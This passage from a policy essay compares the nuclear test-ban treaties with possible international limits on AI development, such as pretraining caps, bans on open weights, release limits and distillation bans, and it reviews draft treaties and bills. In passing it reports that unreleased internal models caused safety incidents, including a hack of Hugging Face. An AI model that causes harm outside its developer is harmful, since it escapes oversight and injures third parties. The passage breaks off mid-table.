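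The Chinese experts said they needed only a few more tests, for explosives less likely to go off in an accident. They thought China might stop by September 1996 if the nuclear powers promised not to use nuclear weapons first. China then carried out seven more tests, the last in July 1996. *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests* (Kulacki, 2025) gives a different reason for these tests. China's existing warheads were too big and heavy for its new road-mobile long-range missile, and its designers needed time to perfect a smaller warhead. France also held a final series of six tests in 1995 and 1996.

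China signed the comprehensive treaty that September without the promise about first use. It had finished its most pressing tests, but refusing to sign would also have harmed it more than in 1963. Shen had warned that other countries might blame China if there was no ban, and that an American senator wanted to make China's trade status depend on its testing. He advised the government to finish the necessary tests by about 1996 and shift its research towards computer simulation. Kennedy and Khrushchev had likewise finished their atmospheric tests before agreeing to ban them.

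### Why the 1996 treaty is not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size in every environment. It set up a worldwide monitoring network and allows on-site inspections, but inspections cannot begin until the treaty takes effect.

The negotiators in Geneva worked by consensus, so India was able to block the text. It argued that the treaty committed nobody to disarm and left the nuclear powers free to improve their weapons in the laboratory. The talks ended without agreement in August 1996. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), an article from a doctors' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, describes how supporters then took the unusual step of bringing the treaty to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September.

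The 1963 treaty took effect once three governments had ratified it, but the 1996 treaty needs ratification by 44 named countries that had nuclear reactors. Any one of them can keep it from taking effect, and nine still do. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), a Russian newspaper report for the treaty's thirtieth anniversary, counts 179 ratifications and notes that Russia blames the United States for the delay.

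The American Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999. The vote was 48 in favor and 51 against, and approval required a two-thirds majority. Opponents worried about the reliability of American weapons and about whether anyone could catch Russia or China cheating. Both worries applied less strongly to the partial ban, which let the laboratories keep testing and was easier to check.

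Governments have mostly behaved as if the 1996 treaty were in force. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have tested since then. A country that has signed a treaty but not ratified it must not defeat the treaty's purpose, so China, Russia and the United States already have some legal duty not to test.

### Computers in place of explosions

American officials interpret the treaty as banning any explosion with a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. This allows subcritical experiments, in which scientists compress plutonium with ordinary explosives without starting such a reaction. The United States has carried out 34 of these in Nevada since 1992 and, according to SWP, plans to increase the rate to three a year by the end of the decade. It also uses powerful X-ray machines, a giant laser and some of the world's fastest computers for this work. The whole programme costs between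 10 and 16 billion dollars a year.

Scientists need results from real explosions to calibrate and check their simulations. The United States has many such results, while China has few and recorded them with cruder instruments. In Beijing in 1993, a Chinese expert asked whether simulation meant the Americans could do without tests. Paine thought simulation was enough to maintain existing weapons, but said American experts disagreed about how far it could help them design new ones.

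This makes simulation less equally available as a substitute than underground testing was in 1963. A latecomer with money and time could learn to test underground, as India did. But if simulation depends on the results of past explosions, a latecomer that joins a full ban can't add to the results it has. Physics experiments may narrow the gap, and Kulacki thinks China and the United States may both now be able to develop reliable new warheads without explosions.

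Simulation also leaves uncertainties, which SWP finds mainly concern secondary effects such as the electromagnetic pulse and the fires a nuclear weapon starts. The Joint Chiefs were already worried about the pulse in July 1963, and resuming underground tests would not settle the matter.

### The dispute of 2025 and 2026

On 29 October 2025, shortly before meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" because other countries were testing. *Experts*, a Defense News report (Losey 2025), describes the confusion over what he meant. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, spoke of resuming testing. Two days later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the planned tests would check the other parts of the weapons without nuclear explosions.

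Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, ordered his military to prepare options for testing. According to the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms control experts, Putin's spokesman said Russia would keep to the moratorium unless the United States tested first. China said it would keep to its own moratorium.

In February 2026 the American government published details of a suspected Chinese test. On 22 June 2020 a monitoring station in Kazakhstan had recorded two small tremors 12 seconds apart, which American analysts traced to Lop Nur, China's test site. By SWP's account, the State Department estimated the yield at 10 tons of TNT. If the Chinese had muffled the explosion in a cavern, the true yield would have been 20 to 40 times greater:

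10 × 20 = 200 tons, and 10 × 40 = 400 tons.

The second tremor might have been the cavern collapsing. Weitz's *Chinese Nuclear Testing Allegations* gives a starting estimate of only about five tons, which would halve both results. The international network can reliably detect only explosions of at least 500 to 1,000 tons, so nobody has independently confirmed the American account.

A yield of 200 tons would be too large for an ordinary laboratory experiment, but that figure depends on assuming a cavern. SWP considers the evidence inconclusive but thinks the accusation should be taken seriously. China called the accusation "entirely unfounded" and an excuse for the United States to resume its own tests. American officials had an interest in making it, since they were also calling for a new arms control treaty that would include China.

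In March 2026 the State Department's arms control chief, Thomas DiNanno, told senators that refraining from tests while Russia and China tested in secret put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage". But he also said that any American test would be underground, to avoid fallout. So even an administration that was considering a return to testing ruled out the tests that the 1963 treaty forbids. The partial ban has become a very strong norm, but 63 years later governments still treat underground testing separately.

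By the autumn the United States and China were also discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) cites a CNN report that China had first suggested them earlier in the year. Guancha's *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, adds that the informal talks had covered test sites, though China still refused three-way arms negotiations with the United States and Russia. Under President Biden, China and Russia had both declined an invitation to the Nevada site. On 30 September, the United States set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its ability to detect muffled nuclear tests. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) links the experiment to the alleged test of 2020.

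### Who would gain from new tests?

Many American opponents of new tests think that China would benefit most. Heather Williams, an analyst quoted by Mathis, in *Should the US resume nuclear testing?*, says that Beijing resents the "asymmetry in test data". SWP's totals show how large it is:

| Country | Tests so far | Increase from ten more tests |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,054 | 0.9 per cent |
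| Soviet Union | 715 | 1.4 per cent |
| China | 45 | 22 per cent |

Designers also tend to learn less from each further test. China could use new tests to make lighter warheads, according to The National Interest's *Why China's Alleged Nuclear Testing Makes Case for Ratifying the Test Ban*. It could then put several on each missile and build more warheads from its limited plutonium. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China already has about 600 warheads.

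DiNanno's complaint does not refute this argument. Even if China is testing in secret, it would probably gain more if the United States resumed testing openly, because China could then follow with proper instruments and larger explosions than it can hide. Secret testing would still mean that the ban restrains the United States more than China, and small tests can be useful. The Chinese experts said in 1993 that explosions below one kiloton could have great military significance.

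These Americans make much the same argument as the Chinese critics of 1993, but they use it as a reason to keep the ban. Kulacki heard a Chinese weapons scientist tell colleagues in 2002 that the superpowers had wanted the comprehensive treaty to lock in their lead. Whether or not that was their motive in 1996, keeping that lead is now one of the main arguments in Washington for not testing.

China may still be better off with the ban. It would learn more than the United States from a new round of tests, but it would also face American, Russian and perhaps Indian weapons improved by testing. Paine told his hosts in 1993 that a ban could hold back India's development of hydrogen bombs. A ban can therefore favour the leader and still leave a latecomer safer than if everyone tested. The leader may also reject a treaty that favours it if it doubts that the others will comply, as the Senate did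 in 1999.

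## Which ways of developing AI the leaders could give up cheaply

The United States could accept a ban on atmospheric tests in 1963 because it had already carried out more than 200 of them and could keep testing underground. An international limit on artificial intelligence (AI) would resemble the treaty if it banned one way of developing or using AI but allowed another that suited the leading developers nearly as well.

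The leaders are mostly American companies, above all OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They sell access to their best AI models but keep the models themselves secret. The latecomers include the Chinese companies Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax, as well as smaller developers and governments elsewhere.

### How companies develop and use a model

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn one piece of text into another. The philosopher Toby Ord divides the work on a model into pretraining, post-training and deployment (Ord, 2025, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*).

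In **pretraining**, the developer starts with random weights and a huge collection of text. The model predicts the next fragment, and software compares the prediction with the real fragment and adjusts the weights to make a better prediction more likely. Developers measure the size of a run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The European Union applies extra rules to models that took more than about 10^25 operations to train.

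**Reinforcement learning** is an important part of post-training. The model attempts a task many times, software scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make attempts like the best ones more common. The method works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming.

**Inference** means running a model to produce an answer, and **inference compute** is the computing power this takes. Since late 2024 developers have offered "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length in writing before they answer. The answer is often better when the model writes out more reasoning.

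A developer that publishes a model with **open weights** lets anyone with enough chips run and change it. **Distillation** means training one model on the outputs of another. A company can distil its own expensive model into a cheaper one, or train a model on answers collected from a competitor's. **Internal use** means a company's staff run a model, often to help build the next one, without offering it to customers.

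The history of the test ban suggests four questions about any proposed limit:

1. Have the leaders already got most of what they wanted from the method?
2. Do they have a good substitute that the limit allows?
3. Do latecomers still need the method?
4. Can outsiders detect the method more easily than the substitute?

The answer to each of the four questions was mostly yes for atmospheric tests in 1963. Leaders also lose little by giving up a method they never wanted, as American planners never wanted a 100-megaton bomb. If all four answers were yes for a limit, leaders could easily accept it, but that wouldn't show that the limit did any good.

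### A cap on single pretraining runs

Governments could cap the size of any one pretraining run and leave reinforcement learning and inference alone. In late 2024 this might have looked like a very small sacrifice for the leading developers. Ord cites reports that models much bigger than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, were only modestly more useful, perhaps because developers were running out of good text. OpenAI had also just announced o1, a reasoning model whose mathematics scores rose with more reinforcement learning and more inference. In 2025 OpenAI used less computing to train its flagship GPT-5 than it had used for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry.

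Final training runs, which produce the models that companies release, are also a small part of what developers spend on research. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share at three companies:

| Company | Yearly spending on research compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6 per cent |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3 per cent |
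| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6 per cent |

Final training runs took a small share of the spending. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released, and a cap on final runs wouldn't restrict any of that. But the companies could still lose a lot under such a cap, because they carry out many of the experiments to learn how to make the final run succeed.

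The leaders still seem to want large training runs. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to them once it had learned to use reinforcement learning well at scale. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI has also committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, though this includes the cost of serving customers. In November 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security, as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which shows that Anthropic had not outgrown pretraining.

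Inference can replace pretraining only up to a point. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) reports that models trained with about 10^25 operations scored 70 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions after producing about 111,000 tokens, or fragments of text. Models trained with a tenth as many operations had to produce 1.6 million tokens to reach the same score, about 14 times as many. The paper gives the ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25, which doesn't match those token counts. Both figures fall within an earlier estimate of 10 to 100.

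Extra inference also stops helping beyond some point, and models with more training scored higher at any level of inference. For some hard tasks, extra inference was a poorer substitute for training. OpenAI released two open models on the same day, one with about nine times as much training as the other. On a test of scientific programming, the larger model's score rose about five times as much for each extra token, but on another test the smaller one gained more. The institute that hosted Ruiloba Portilla's fellowship has proposed a treaty based on training caps, so it had a reason to welcome evidence that caps still work. But other researchers can check most of these test scores.

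A cap on pretraining would be easier to check than one on inference. Ord notes that a large training run works best with its chips in one data centre, which needs a great deal of electricity, while companies can spread inference over many sites. Reinforcement learning is a harder case, because a company can do it in the same building as pretraining, and an observer who knew only how many chips and how much power the building used could not tell the two apart.

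### What a cap would cost each side

An invented example shows how such a cap could fall on a leader and on a latecomer. It assumes that:

- The cap forbids pretraining runs above 10^25 operations, but companies may keep using models they trained earlier.
- The leader has a model pretrained with 10^26 operations and wanted to build one with 10^27. The latecomer has one with 10^25 and wanted one with 10^26.
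- Both pay $2 an hour for a chip that can do 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, and they get a quarter of that speed from it.
- A model with a tenth of the pretraining needs 25 times as much inference to do the same task, and can always do it in the end.
- Each company's hard tasks would cost 10 cents of inference on the model it wanted to build, so they cost $2.50 on the model it has.
- The leader's customers want 2 billion hard tasks done while the model is on sale, and the latecomer's want 100 million. The cap doesn't change the cost of easier tasks.
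- Both companies are equally good at reinforcement learning, and the cap doesn't change what they spend on it.

Denain and Wu's formula for the cost of a run gives, for 10^26 operations,

10^26 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.25 × 3,600) × $2 ≈ $225 million,

and ten times that for 10^27. The cap also saves each company the cost of the run it wanted, so

loss = hard tasks × extra inference cost per task − cost of the forbidden run.

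| | Extra inference | Forbidden run | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 2 billion × $2.40 = $4.8 billion | $2.25 billion | $2.55 billion |
| Latecomer | 100 million × $2.40 = $240 million | $225 million | $15 million |

By this measure the leader loses far more. A pretraining run costs the same however many people use the model, but the cost of extra inference grows with every customer, so a company with few customers gives up little. If the ratio is 14 instead of 25, the leader's loss falls to $350 million. The latecomer then loses nothing, because extra inference would already be cheaper for it than the run.

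But the table leaves out the latecomer's worst problem, which is that the leader's model can do the latecomer's hard tasks for 10 cents each, while the latecomer has to spend $2.50. Without the cap, the latecomer could have closed that gap for $225 million. The agreement lets the leader keep its existing model, much as the test ban let the nuclear powers keep the results of their atmospheric tests. If the leader had to retire the model, the latecomer would lose much less by signing.

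The 1963 treaty forbade even a newcomer's first atmospheric test, but a high cap on pretraining would restrict only the leaders until latecomers reached it. At the prices in the example, MiniMax's entire yearly spending on research compute would not have paid for one run of 10^26 operations.

The substitute could also improve. AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, started from random play. It searched many possible continuations before each move, which made its play stronger but slower. Training then adjusted the model to pick the stronger moves without searching, and the program repeated the cycle with the better model. After 36 hours it had passed the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days it played at a professional level even with the search turned off.

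Ord thinks developers might improve language models in a similar way, using expensive inference to create training material for the next model, but in 2025 he had not seen anyone do this successfully. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance on one set of tests was falling about 73-fold a year, which makes such material much cheaper to produce. If the method works well, a cap on pretraining would restrict the leaders less each year, as the Americans found with some of their underground tests.

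### A ban on open weights

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already keep the weights of their most advanced models secret, so they could accept a ban on publishing such weights without changing much. Some of their strongest competitors publish theirs and would have to stop.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the day each major open model came out and looked back to the first day a closed model on public sale had scored as well on the same index:

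| Open model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

By 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and this gap grows daily until a better open model appears. The gap is longer on Epoch AI's own index, where the best open models had been about four months behind on average since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

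Closed developers may be further ahead than this, because the comparisons leave out their unreleased models. But customers can only compare what is on sale. When Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on sale in October, an independent tester scored it at 55, above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, both at 53. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 but cost twice as much to use, as Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. A ban on open weights would help the leaders by removing some of this competition.

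Moonshot would lose something it needs if it stopped publishing its models' weights. In July 2026 it stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3, because it didn't have enough computing power to serve them. Krywko (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*, explains that publishing the weights lets other organisations run the model on their own chips, so it can spread much further than Moonshot's own capacity would allow. Moonshot can also sell access directly, as it did with K3.1 Pro for 12 days before the weights were due, but selling access is a poor substitute for publishing weights when the company is short of chips.

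Users who could never train a large model would lose too. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, and a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model and published everything. A ban on only the most advanced models would not affect small projects like the broadcaster's, but it would stop later projects of that kind from building on better models.

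The United States as a whole would also give something up under the ban. Meta published the first open model to approach the frontier, Llama 2, in 2023, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, and Amazon released Ergo in December 2026. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that August that the White House planned to exempt open models from a voluntary review of advanced AI. About a week later, officials were reportedly preparing to include them, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026).

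Publication is very easy to detect, since any government can download a published model. Selling access is also public, but a developer that quietly gave its weights to a few partners would be much harder to catch. The ban would come too late for models already published, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Latecomers could keep using Kimi K3.1 Pro indefinitely and would lose only its successors.

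That loss of control is also the best argument for a ban. A company can block a customer who uses a closed model to plan an attack, but it can't recall published weights or stop people from removing their safeguards. Krywko quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who called a world dominated by open models "a dystopian hellscape". OpenAI would profit from a ban, but Ball could still be right about the danger, just as fallout was harmful whether or not the nuclear powers still needed atmospheric tests.

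### Limits on release that leave internal use free

The closest AI equivalent to moving nuclear tests underground would be a rule that stopped companies from releasing their most powerful models but let staff keep using them. Mills says that OpenAI and Anthropic have unreleased models far more powerful than those they sell, and that many employees doubt the companies can release them safely. People at both companies have debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

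The leaders still need to sell their models. Roughly half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went on inference for its products, which about a billion people use. Epoch AI worked out from press reports that Anthropic took in about $4.5 billion that year and spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference. Without customers, Anthropic would have had to raise much more from investors to pay for its research.

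A limit on only the newest models would cost the companies less, because they could go on selling older ones. They could also keep many of a new model's benefits by using it themselves. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years. OpenAI's researchers are increasingly using AI in their own work, and Epoch AI found in October that the value of their coding agent use was doubling roughly every month.

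Some observers think using models internally is becoming more valuable than releasing them. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), an August 2026 conversation with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, discusses how companies were shifting computing from inference to training as AI came closer to improving itself. A Chinese summary, 许's *SemiAnalysis创始人：到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, attributes the shift to a higher expected return from internal research than from selling the model's output. If that is right, the leaders could eventually lose little by accepting a limit on release. But this is an analyst's forecast, and the companies need revenue in the meantime.

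Latecomers would lose access to the best models, which they use as customers and study as competitors. Denain and Wu list several ways a developer can learn from the leaders: studying how their models behave, training on their outputs, or discovering that something is possible and concentrating on it. Almost all of these become harder when the leaders stop releasing models. But the latecomers' own products would face weaker competition until they reached the level the rule banned from release.

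A limit on releasing new models would be expensive for the leaders unless latecomers joined too. If Moonshot is about three months behind, a leader that held back its new models for much longer than that would soon be selling something worse than what people could download for free. The three nuclear powers did not have this problem, since French and Chinese tests did not make American, Soviet or British bombs less useful.

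Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not how it uses its models internally. Ord points out that the European rules for large models apply only once a company puts a model on the market, so a company could make its best models much more capable without outsiders knowing. Governments would have roughly the same difficulty detecting this as they had with small underground tests, except that they have no equivalent of seismometers for AI.

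Underground tests usually kept their fallout in the ground, but an AI model can cause harm outside a company even if the company hasn't released it. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A rule like the 1963 treaty's clause on debris that crosses a border would hold a company responsible when its internal model caused harm outside the company.

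### A ban on distilling competitors' models

The leaders would give up very little by promising not to distil each other's models, because they could still generate training material with their own. Such a ban would be even more one-sided than a ban on open weights.

Latecomers seem to benefit from distillation, though outsiders can't tell how much. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, more than it attributed to DeepSeek or Moonshot. If MiniMax could learn from Claude what works, it would need fewer experiments and could put more of its budget into final training runs. Its estimated share for final runs is the highest in Denain and Wu's comparison, but without its video models the estimate falls to about 12 per cent, close to the figures for OpenAI and Z.ai. Three companies are also too few to draw a conclusion from. Testers found that Z.ai's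 GLM-5 often gave its name as Claude, which could come from distillation or from the large amount of AI-written text on the web.

Latecomers can also learn by reading published research, doing their own reinforcement learning and building on open models. These methods are slower or more expensive than copying the best closed model, so a ban on copying would probably delay latecomers without stopping them.

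Verification is the greatest weakness of a ban on distillation. Distilling a competitor's model through its public service looks like ordinary use from the outside, and usually only the company that runs the service has the records. In 1963 each side could use its own instruments to check the other's compliance, whereas a government accused of tolerating distillation would have to take the word of a foreign company with a commercial interest in the case.

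Companies don't need a treaty to defend themselves, either. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced safeguards that prevent customers from altering the record of a conversation and separate older models from newer ones. The newsletter writer Zhou Zhou describes these measures in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) and says the US government had no comprehensive policy on distillation at the time. A treaty would also require the Chinese government to police its own companies for the benefit of American ones, and it is hard to see what China would get in return.

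### Promises about uses nobody wants

Governments find it easiest to rule out what they do not want to do. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France declared that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control such decisions.

Neither president gave up a plan by making this promise. Leaders of nuclear powers have strong reasons to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons for themselves, and they already have officers and procedures for carrying it out. The promise also still allows AI to analyse warnings of an attack, suggest targets and draft the options that a president sees. A president with ten minutes to decide might depend so heavily on that analysis that human control would mean very little.

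The promise could still matter, because some government may later want such a system. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for sending launch orders if an attack had killed the country's leaders. By most accounts a few officers in a bunker still had to make the final decision, and the designers had considered doing without them. Such a system would probably most tempt a country that has a small arsenal and little warning time, and fears that an enemy could destroy its weapons before anyone gave an order. New nuclear powers are more likely than old ones to be in that position.

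Outsiders cannot verify a government's promise to leave launch decisions to people. Whether a person or a program makes the final decision depends on software and procedures that every nuclear power keeps secret, and the uses of AI that the promise permits are hidden in the same systems. A test ban that could not be verified would have been worthless to Kennedy. The launch promise can last without inspection only because no government currently has much reason to break it.

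### The five limits compared

| Limit | Are leaders finished with the method? | Do they have a substitute? | Do latecomers need it? | Is it easier to see than the substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on pretraining runs | No, they still want large runs | Partly, through reinforcement learning and inference | Yes, once they reach the cap | Yes for inference, less so for reinforcement learning |
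| Ban on open weights | Most never relied on it | Yes, selling access | Yes, especially if short of chips | Yes, unless developers share weights privately |
| Limit on release, with internal use free | No, sales pay for research | Partly, through internal research | Yes, for access and for learning from leaders | Yes |
| Ban on distilling competitors' models | They have little need of it | Yes, their own models | Probably, but nobody knows how much | No |
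| No AI control of nuclear launch | They never wanted it | Yes, human officers with AI advice | Perhaps, if their arsenal is small | No |

An international agreement also has to suit more than one country. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union both led in atmospheric testing, so each could give it up. Bans on open weights and on distillation would do little harm to American companies but a good deal to Chinese ones, so China would have strong reasons to refuse, as it had in 1963. Of these five limits, the promise about nuclear launch is the easiest for both governments to accept, and they have already made it.

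## Would proposed AI limits bind the leaders?

Leading AI developers could most easily accept a limit that banned one method and left them a good substitute. The most detailed proposal for an international agreement would ban most of the substitutes too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group whose researchers think advanced AI could cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues want to delay artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until developers can build it safely, which they think could take decades.

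### A draft treaty that covers the substitutes

Under the draft, the rules for training a model depend on how many arithmetic operations the training takes:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | Free |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| More than 10^23 of further training on an existing model | Banned |

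Developers have already trained models above the cap. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, and Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models exceeded the cap by mid-2025.

The separate limit on existing models would close the easiest way around a cap on pretraining, which is to train those models further. Reinforcement learning counts as further training, so a company with a model pretrained on 10^26 operations could add at most a thousandth as many.

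Governments would also have to know where the chips are. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s can do 10^22 operations in about a week but would take two years to reach 10^24, so a small hidden group of chips would be little use for a banned run.

The most controversial part is a ban on some research. Better methods have cut the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability by about three times a year. If that continued for *t* years, a run at the cap could produce what would take

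10^24 × 3^*t*

operations today. After three years that is 2.7 × 10^25. After a little over four years, a run of 10^22 operations, which needs no approval, could do what 10^24 does now. The draft would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose models much cheaper to train, spreads training over many small sites or improves AI chips. Inspectors would allow only listed techniques in the larger runs and would interview researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 of them.

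Inference is the main activity the draft would still allow. Companies could keep running their existing models and make them reason for longer before answering. Scher and colleagues admit that checking what existing models are doing is much harder than checking whether anyone is training a new one. In August 2025 they didn't think this mattered much, because existing models did not seem able to help much in building better ones. That assumption is weaker now that OpenAI and Anthropic use their models heavily in their own research. The draft would make it illegal to use a model for banned research, but a data centre used for that research might look much like one used to answer customers' questions.

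Still, the leaders would lose the next generation of models and most ways of improving the present one. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan gives up America's technological lead. By the standard of Downs and his co-authors, this would be a very deep treaty, and its enforcement is correspondingly strong. Members could respond to a violation with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, air strikes. The plan's sponsors say the political will for it does not exist.

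### Three bills in Congress

American lawmakers are working on more modest limits. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress in early December 2026, one of them still a discussion draft. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

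Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law, so it would require little of the leading companies that they don't already do. Requiring approval for release also does less to restrict a company that can get much of a model's value by using it internally.

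The SAFE AI Act would go further. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models both before staff used them and before customers did. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what they put into developing a model. A bound on capabilities would apply whether the improvement came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or a method not yet invented. CAISI could also require human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research.

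But the bill would only give CAISI the power to set such bounds. An agency sympathetic to the companies might set them above anything the companies planned to do. Most of the measures would also not take effect for 18 months, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If training methods keep improving threefold a year, developers will need only about a fifth as many operations after 18 months to reach a given level of capability (3^1.5 ≈ 5.2). So a limit on operations written today would be much looser by the time it took effect.

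Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, described it as "a floor – not a ceiling" because states could pass stricter laws (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But it would still be American law, so it would hold back OpenAI and Anthropic while Moonshot went on training in China. This is roughly the reverse of Zhou Enlai's complaint in 1963.

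In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed another bill, which would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Because the bill bans the result and names no method, a company could not get round it by switching methods. However, it would be hard to know when to apply the ban. Scher and colleagues would also rather limit what models can do than how much computing goes into them, but they point out that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

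### Promises between governments

International talks have produced much less. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that people must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. As announced, the compact would not ban any method. A rule on human oversight could hold back the leaders in AI if it stopped them from letting AI run their research, since they are closest to being able to do so.

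President Trump and President Xi also discussed AI that month in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but did not explain what these would be. According to China's account, the two countries should always keep AI under human control. Nobody can tell who would lose by a guardrail until someone writes down what it forbids. The 1963 treaty's promise to seek an end to all tests was similarly easy to agree to and set no deadline.

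### Anthropic's six weeks

One leader, Anthropic, has already limited itself by delaying the training of its next model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed the delay in an essay, as Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said the company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning that the model reliably acts as its developers intend. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

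Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a model-based estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The model comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where he works.

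The two men were measuring different things. Amodei was thinking of when Anthropic's next big model would be ready, and Lifland of when AI would become dangerous. Anthropic is still doing research during the delay, so if the forecast is right, other work makes up for nearly all the lost time:

3 days ÷ 42 days ≈ 7 per cent.

The forecast suggests only that Anthropic could pause pretraining for a few weeks without slowing its overall progress much, not that a permanent ban would have as little effect.

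A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would now use the computing power for post-training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Outsiders have no good way to check. The delay may be worthwhile even if it doesn't slow anything down, since its stated purpose was to improve security and alignment.

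Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also proposed laws for the whole industry. One is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland's forecasts for these are much larger:

| Measure | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
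|---|---|---|
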